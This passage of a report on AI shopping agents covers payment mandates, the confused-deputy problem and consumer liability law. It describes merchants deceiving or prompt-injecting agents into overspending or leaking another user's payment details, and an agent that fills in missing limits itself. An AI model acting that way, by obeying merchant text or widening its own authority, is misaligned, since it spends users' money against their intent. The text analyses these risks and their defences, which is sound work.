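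The defences for the first two cases can be close to complete, because a relay attacker can't make two connections share one secret and a gateway can't sign for the manager's agent. In the other two cases, the defences only make a bad purchase less likely or less costly.

AP2's first version listed an agent's misreading of a request as a separate problem from whether the request was authentic. For purchases in the user's absence, it required the agent to restate its understanding of what to buy, and the mandate could include that summary in plain language. This is a sensible protection against misunderstanding, because the manager can correct a summary that says "cake flour" before she signs. It doesn't protect her from a false claim that the agent reads after she has signed and gone to bed.

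Some events fit more than one row. Aviv and colleagues describe an agent that fills in a missing limit itself instead of asking, which produces a mandate broader than the user meant. This can happen without an attacker, but a merchant who knows the agent does this can exploit it. The camera example also combines a developer's mistake with a merchant's deception.

The mill's claim might also have been an honest mistake. If an employee had forgotten to update the website, the agent would have read the same sentence and bought the same flour. A defence that scans for malicious instructions would miss the false claim in either case, but an agent that asked the mill about its stock could have caught it.

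The signed records alone may not be enough to tell these cases apart afterwards. They show what the agent bought and which limits applied, but not necessarily the pages it read or the offers it rejected. Aviv and colleagues recommend tying the relevant parts of this context to the signed documents. An investigator could then see that the agent had read a false claim about stock, though the record would not have prevented the purchase.

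### The confused deputy

Computer security has an older precedent for the manipulated agent. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also kept statistics in a file of its own, so Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to any file in its home directory.

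The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file told the compiler to write the debugging notes there. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system allowed it, and the billing records were lost.

The customer didn't have permission to overwrite the file, but he could give its name to a program that did. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from both the customer and Tymshare. It was supposed to use the customer's authority to write the debugging notes and Tymshare's to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using.

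The compiler case resembles a manipulated shopping agent more closely than a relay attack does. The attacker supplies ordinary input, and a program with genuine authority does the damage. Nobody gets between two parties or forwards anything. Checking that the compiler was genuine, or that it was running on the right machine, would not have protected the billing records.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for his own output file instead of typing a file name. He had no capability for the billing file, so he couldn't direct the compiler to it. An earlier fix had the compiler state whose authority it was using, but this was too limited because some programs needed more than two kinds of authority.

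Louck and colleagues apply a similar idea to the theft of payment details. In the sample software, the agent requests a user's payment methods from the wallet by giving an email address, so a merchant's text can get it to give someone else's address. Their design instead gives the agent a single-use token that works only for the logged-in user, one cart and one merchant, so the agent can no longer specify a user. *DelegateGuard* (2026) extends capabilities to work that one agent hands to another. It also records who may use the authority and for what purpose, and allows the authority to be withdrawn.

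Common software for building agents often lacks even the simpler protection of checking the values in each tool call against a fixed policy. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, found no such check by default in LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex or Stripe's toolkit for agents. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent may use, but an agent with permission to change a payout account can change it to an attacker's. His own control, ScopeGate, compares each call with rules that the model can't edit. It blocked all 48 disguised calls, although an early version had accepted a payment amount that wasn't a number.

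How well the label fits depends on the definition. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves it for cases in which the user who gives the command isn't allowed to access something but the agent is:

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

Here R is the set of permitted accesses. Examples include an employee who gets an agent to show him everyone's salaries and Debi and colleagues' malicious user. The camera purchase doesn't qualify, because the user was entitled to spend her own money and the pressure came from the merchant. It fits Hardy's broader sense more closely, since the agent used the user's authority for the merchant's benefit.

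Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) prefers the broader sense. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* suggests viewing prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy", because language models don't by nature distinguish data from instructions. The Record, a news site, adds in its report on the guidance that the traditional fixes for confused deputies don't apply to language models.

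That is true of the model itself. Hardy's compiler had separate pieces of code for the statistics and the debugging notes, so each piece could use its own capability. A language model reads the user's request and the merchant's description together and may blend them. But the traditional fixes still work for the software around the model, as the single-use token shows. If that software never gives the agent a way to reach another customer's payment details, even a confused model can't use them.

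Capabilities would not have prevented the purchase of the more expensive flour, because the agent used the manager's money, at the right shop, for a purchase she had permitted. It was mistaken about the mill's stock, not about whose authority it was using. The compiler at Tymshare clearly should not have overwritten the billing file, but only the manager can say whether she minds paying extra for the flour.

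## Who bears the loss from a valid but unwanted payment

A bank can owe its customer a refund for a payment that passed every technical check. PSD2, the EU's current payments directive, distinguishes authentication from authorisation. Authentication establishes that the card, PIN or key was genuine. Authorisation means that the customer agreed to the payment or gave somebody the authority to make it. If a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank's record that somebody used her card isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorised it.

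Most of these protections are for consumers. The restaurant manager has weaker rights in the United States because she buys flour for a business. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, explains that a business and its bank can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally binds the business even if nobody authorised it.

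### American law on lent and stolen cards

Regulation E covers debit card transactions and other electronic transfers from US consumer accounts. It defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it (reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*).

eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits what the consumer can lose. She is liable for at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that her card is lost or stolen, and at most $500 if she takes longer. If an unauthorised transfer appears on her statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days, she may also have to pay, with no fixed limit, for later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented.

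These limits don't help a customer who lends someone her card. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given. The customer is "fully liable" unless she had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. If she lends her card for a $200 pair of shoes and the borrower spends $350, she may have to bear all $350. She would have lost no more than $50 if a thief had taken the card and she had reported it promptly.

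The result is different if the other person obtained the card or PIN through fraud or robbery. The CFPB's 2021 *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that a customer tricked by a criminal into sharing account details has not "furnished" access to her account.

*Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, a company that handles payment disputes, compares Regulation E with Regulation Z, which covers credit cards. Under Regulation Z, the consumer is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised use, but the test of authority is broader than Regulation E's. It includes apparent authority, which roughly means that the consumer's own conduct made it reasonable to believe somebody was acting for her. But Goodwin notes that she can dispute a purchase if she didn't accept the goods or the seller didn't deliver them as agreed.

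### European and British law on consent

Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017), which apply in the UK, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer has consented to it. EU law has the same basic rule. According to Zammit and Savona, under existing EU law the payer's bank generally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the payer was grossly negligent. Chargeflow describes the UK position similarly and adds an exception for a payer who commits fraud.

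The EU is replacing its payment rules with a Payment Services Regulation, which was not yet law in early November 2026. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 and that Parliament still had to vote. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, so customers can't rely on it before the second half of 2028.

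The compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) spells out several points that matter for relays and agents:

- A payment is unauthorised if a third party initiated or modified it without the customer's consent, including by using security credentials obtained through fraud.
- Gross negligence means "a significant degree of carelessness", such as keeping a readable PIN beside the card. A court should consider how new and complex the fraud was, and whether the bank had given clear warnings.
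- Contract terms that increase the consumer's burden of proof have no effect.
- Banks must offer spending limits and refuse any payment that exceeds one. If a customer raises her limit remotely, the increase normally takes effect after four hours.

According to Freshfields, a bank will be able to delay a refund for up to 15 business days if it has objective reasons to suspect the customer of fraud.

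### Four disputed payments

The table applies these rules to a US debit card and to a consumer in the EU or UK. The answers for agents are predictions, because the rules were written for people.

| Case | US debit card | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves relay a card without its holder's knowledge | Unauthorised | Unauthorised |
| A caller deceives the holder into presenting her card and PIN | Unauthorised | Unauthorised, but the bank may allege gross negligence |
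| A merchant manipulates an agent into overspending within its signed limits | Probably authorised | Probably authorised |
| An agent exceeds its signed limits | Possibly authorised | Probably unauthorised |

The commuter has the simplest claim, since she neither agreed to the payment nor received the goods. Carrying a bank card in a coat pocket is hardly gross negligence. The American time limits do not fit her case well, because the two-day period starts when a customer learns her card is lost or stolen, and she still has hers.

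A cardholder who taps her card on her own phone, as the Dutch fraud victims did, also has a good claim in the United States. Her card never left her hand, but the CFPB's commentary lists PINs as access devices, so a criminal who tricks her into typing hers has obtained an access device by fraud. Under European law, she didn't consent to the withdrawal, and the dispute will probably be over whether she was grossly negligent in entering the PIN.

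The new EU regulation should make that argument less important. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a bank will have to refund a customer in full if a scammer posing as its employee tricks her into approving a payment, as long as she reports the fraud to the police and tells the bank. In the United States, a victim of "reverse NFC" fraud deposits cash into the scammer's account herself, so Regulation E's definition doesn't cover her loss because nobody else initiated a transfer from her account.

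In an example from AP2's documentation, a buyer lets an agent spend up to $200 on gold sneakers. Suppose a shop falsely claims that its $150 pair is out of stock, and the agent buys a pair for $199. The buyer approved any suitable pair up to $200, and she has the shoes. An American bank can point out that the agent had authority to buy them and that she benefited, and a European bank can point out that she consented.

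The rules on fraud don't help her much, because they deal with criminals who obtain a customer's credentials, whereas this shop deceived her agent and received only a payment that her mandate allowed. The EU text on "modified" payments probably doesn't apply either, since the shop influenced the agent's choice before there was a payment to modify. Her complaint is against the shop for its false claim, and perhaps against the company that provides the agent. The EU text leaves most disputes about the underlying purchase to the payer and the payee.

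If the agent instead spends $350, who bears the loss may depend on the country. A European customer who consented to at most $200 has not consented to this payment. Her bank would presumably have to refund the whole $350, because the rules treat the payment as a unit, and she would have to send the shoes back. In the United States, the customer could bear the full amount, because the agent resembles the co-worker who overspends on a borrowed card.

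AP2's checks should prevent the $350 payment. If the merchant or the credential provider accepts it anyway, she may have a claim against that company even if her bank owes her nothing. A limit she only mentioned to the agent gives her less protection. In the camera example, the bank would see only an $80 payment within an $80 limit.

### Whether an agent counts as a person with a borrowed card

Goodwin considers the question of liability between an American customer and her bank "largely settled". In its view, a customer who gives her credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for the resulting payments, unless she had told the bank to stop accepting that party's payments or the bank breached its own security procedures.

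Other lawyers are less sure. Rosenberg and Mumgaard, in *Shoppers Paradise or Nightmare*, treat payments that exceed the user's limits as an open question. Chargeflow reports that the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American banks, has also questioned whether an agent counts as a person with authority under Regulation E. Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on this question in November 2026.

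The commentary mentions a "person (such as a family member or co-worker)", which doesn't obviously include software. A bank could reply that the company running the agent is a person, or that the agent is a tool and the customer made the payment herself. Under either argument, the payment would not be unauthorised. A customer whose agent used AP2 could answer that she never handed over her card, because the credential provider issued a token for one purchase.

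Goodwin is probably right about purchases within the user's limits, where the bank has a strong case under any of these theories. But it goes too far in calling the whole question settled, because the borrowed-card analogy matters most when an agent exceeds its limits, and the regulator has not yet applied that analogy to software. Chargeflow notes that the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has asked the CFPB to change Regulation E so that consumers who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected.

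Hogan Lovells' *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers* warns of the opposite result, in which banks might have to refund customers who received their goods but say their agent acted without being asked, particularly if nothing shows that the customers themselves agreed. The law firm thinks legislation may be needed to share the losses more fairly. Its concern fits European and British law, where a payment needs the customer's consent, better than it fits the American rule on borrowed cards.

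Commentators agree more widely that the law on disputes between a user and her agent's provider is unsettled. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight that meets all of the user's stated requirements but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She might argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. A court would have to consider what she said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

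### What the card networks' contracts add

According to Chargeflow, the 24 October edition of Visa's rules makes the cardholder responsible for any actions of an "Agentic Payment Provider", the company that lets agents pay on her behalf. The provider must verify her identity, obtain her consent, use only criteria that she has set, and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for agent payments to April 2026.

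These are contract terms within Visa's network. They may help a merchant or bank answer a claim that an agent acted alone, but they don't replace the law on refunds and can't take away a consumer's statutory rights. Goodwin adds that a provider following the network's rules can still face a customer's claim that its agent exceeded the authority she gave it.

Mastercard's published principles call for clear user intent, secure credentials and a verifiable agent, but Chargeflow points out that they don't specify who is liable. Neither network has created a separate dispute process for agent purchases. For now, some products avoid the hardest cases by asking the user to approve each payment. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in the United States on 13 November 2026, requires biometric approval every time, although OpenAI plans to add purchases approved in advance.

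Under existing dispute rules, the merchant often bears the loss. Goodwin warns that an American customer who merely dislikes what her agent chose has an incentive to claim the goods were not as agreed. If the card issuer upholds the claim, it credits her account, and in practice the merchant pays. Large merchants may be able to pass this risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones seldom have the bargaining power.

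### What the records can prove

In both card cases, the evidence that reaches the bank favours the thief. The commuter's bank has a genuine cryptogram, so she has to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as proof that she was in another town. The deceived holder's bank has a correct PIN as well as a genuine cryptogram. Her call history and the malicious app on her phone can show the fraud, so she shouldn't delete the app until someone has examined it.

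A mandate gives a bank or merchant better evidence than a card does, because it identifies the purchase the customer approved or the limits she set. Google presented AP2's chain of mandates at its launch as an audit trail that nobody could later deny and a foundation for accountability. In a dispute, its value to each side depends on what went wrong:

| Dispute | Whom the mandate helps |
|---|---|
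| The $199 sneakers, within the $200 limit | The bank and the merchant, since the purchase matches what she signed |
| The $350 sneakers | The customer, since she can prove the limit; in the US the bank may still refuse a refund |
| The customer says she never approved the mandate | Depends on who signed it and how |

In the last case, much depends on which of AP2's two kinds of user signature was used. If the customer signed with her own digital credential, she has to explain how someone else could have used it. If the agent's provider signed for her, the mandate proves only that the provider recorded her consent, so in a dispute with her the provider would be relying on its own statement. Goodwin advises providers to record what the customer reviewed, when and under what conditions, and considers a checkbox insufficient.

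TinyFish, a company that publishes a newsletter on agents, observes that the records Visa requires show what was processed but not the reasoning behind it. Mandates also leave out the reasoning. The buyer of the $199 sneakers has a valid receipt for shoes within her budget, but she would also need the page with the shop's false claim to show why her agent rejected the cheaper pair.

Providers also need to keep records for as long as customers can make claims. Under current EU law, a customer can have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, so a provider that deleted its order confirmations after Visa's 120-day minimum could have no evidence when a customer makes a claim.

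### Rules that governments are considering

In its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (July 2026), the UK government asked whether its rules on consent, authentication and liability need updating for AI agents, and acknowledged that the existing regulations predate these systems. The consultation closed on 6 October, and Chargeflow found no response by mid-November.

On 11 November, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act with rules for agents that make contracts for consumers. As Chargeflow describes it, users would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only those that meet certain criteria, or none, and would keep their consumer rights in all three cases. An agent's provider would also have to disclose any payment it receives for proposing a purchase and get the user's confirmation.

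The proposal could give customers better evidence, because it would require providers to offer a definite choice about how freely an agent may act. But it doesn't cover financial services, and it leaves the validity of contracts to national law. A customer who chose "no confirmation" would still have to argue about whether she had agreed to her agent's $199 purchase.
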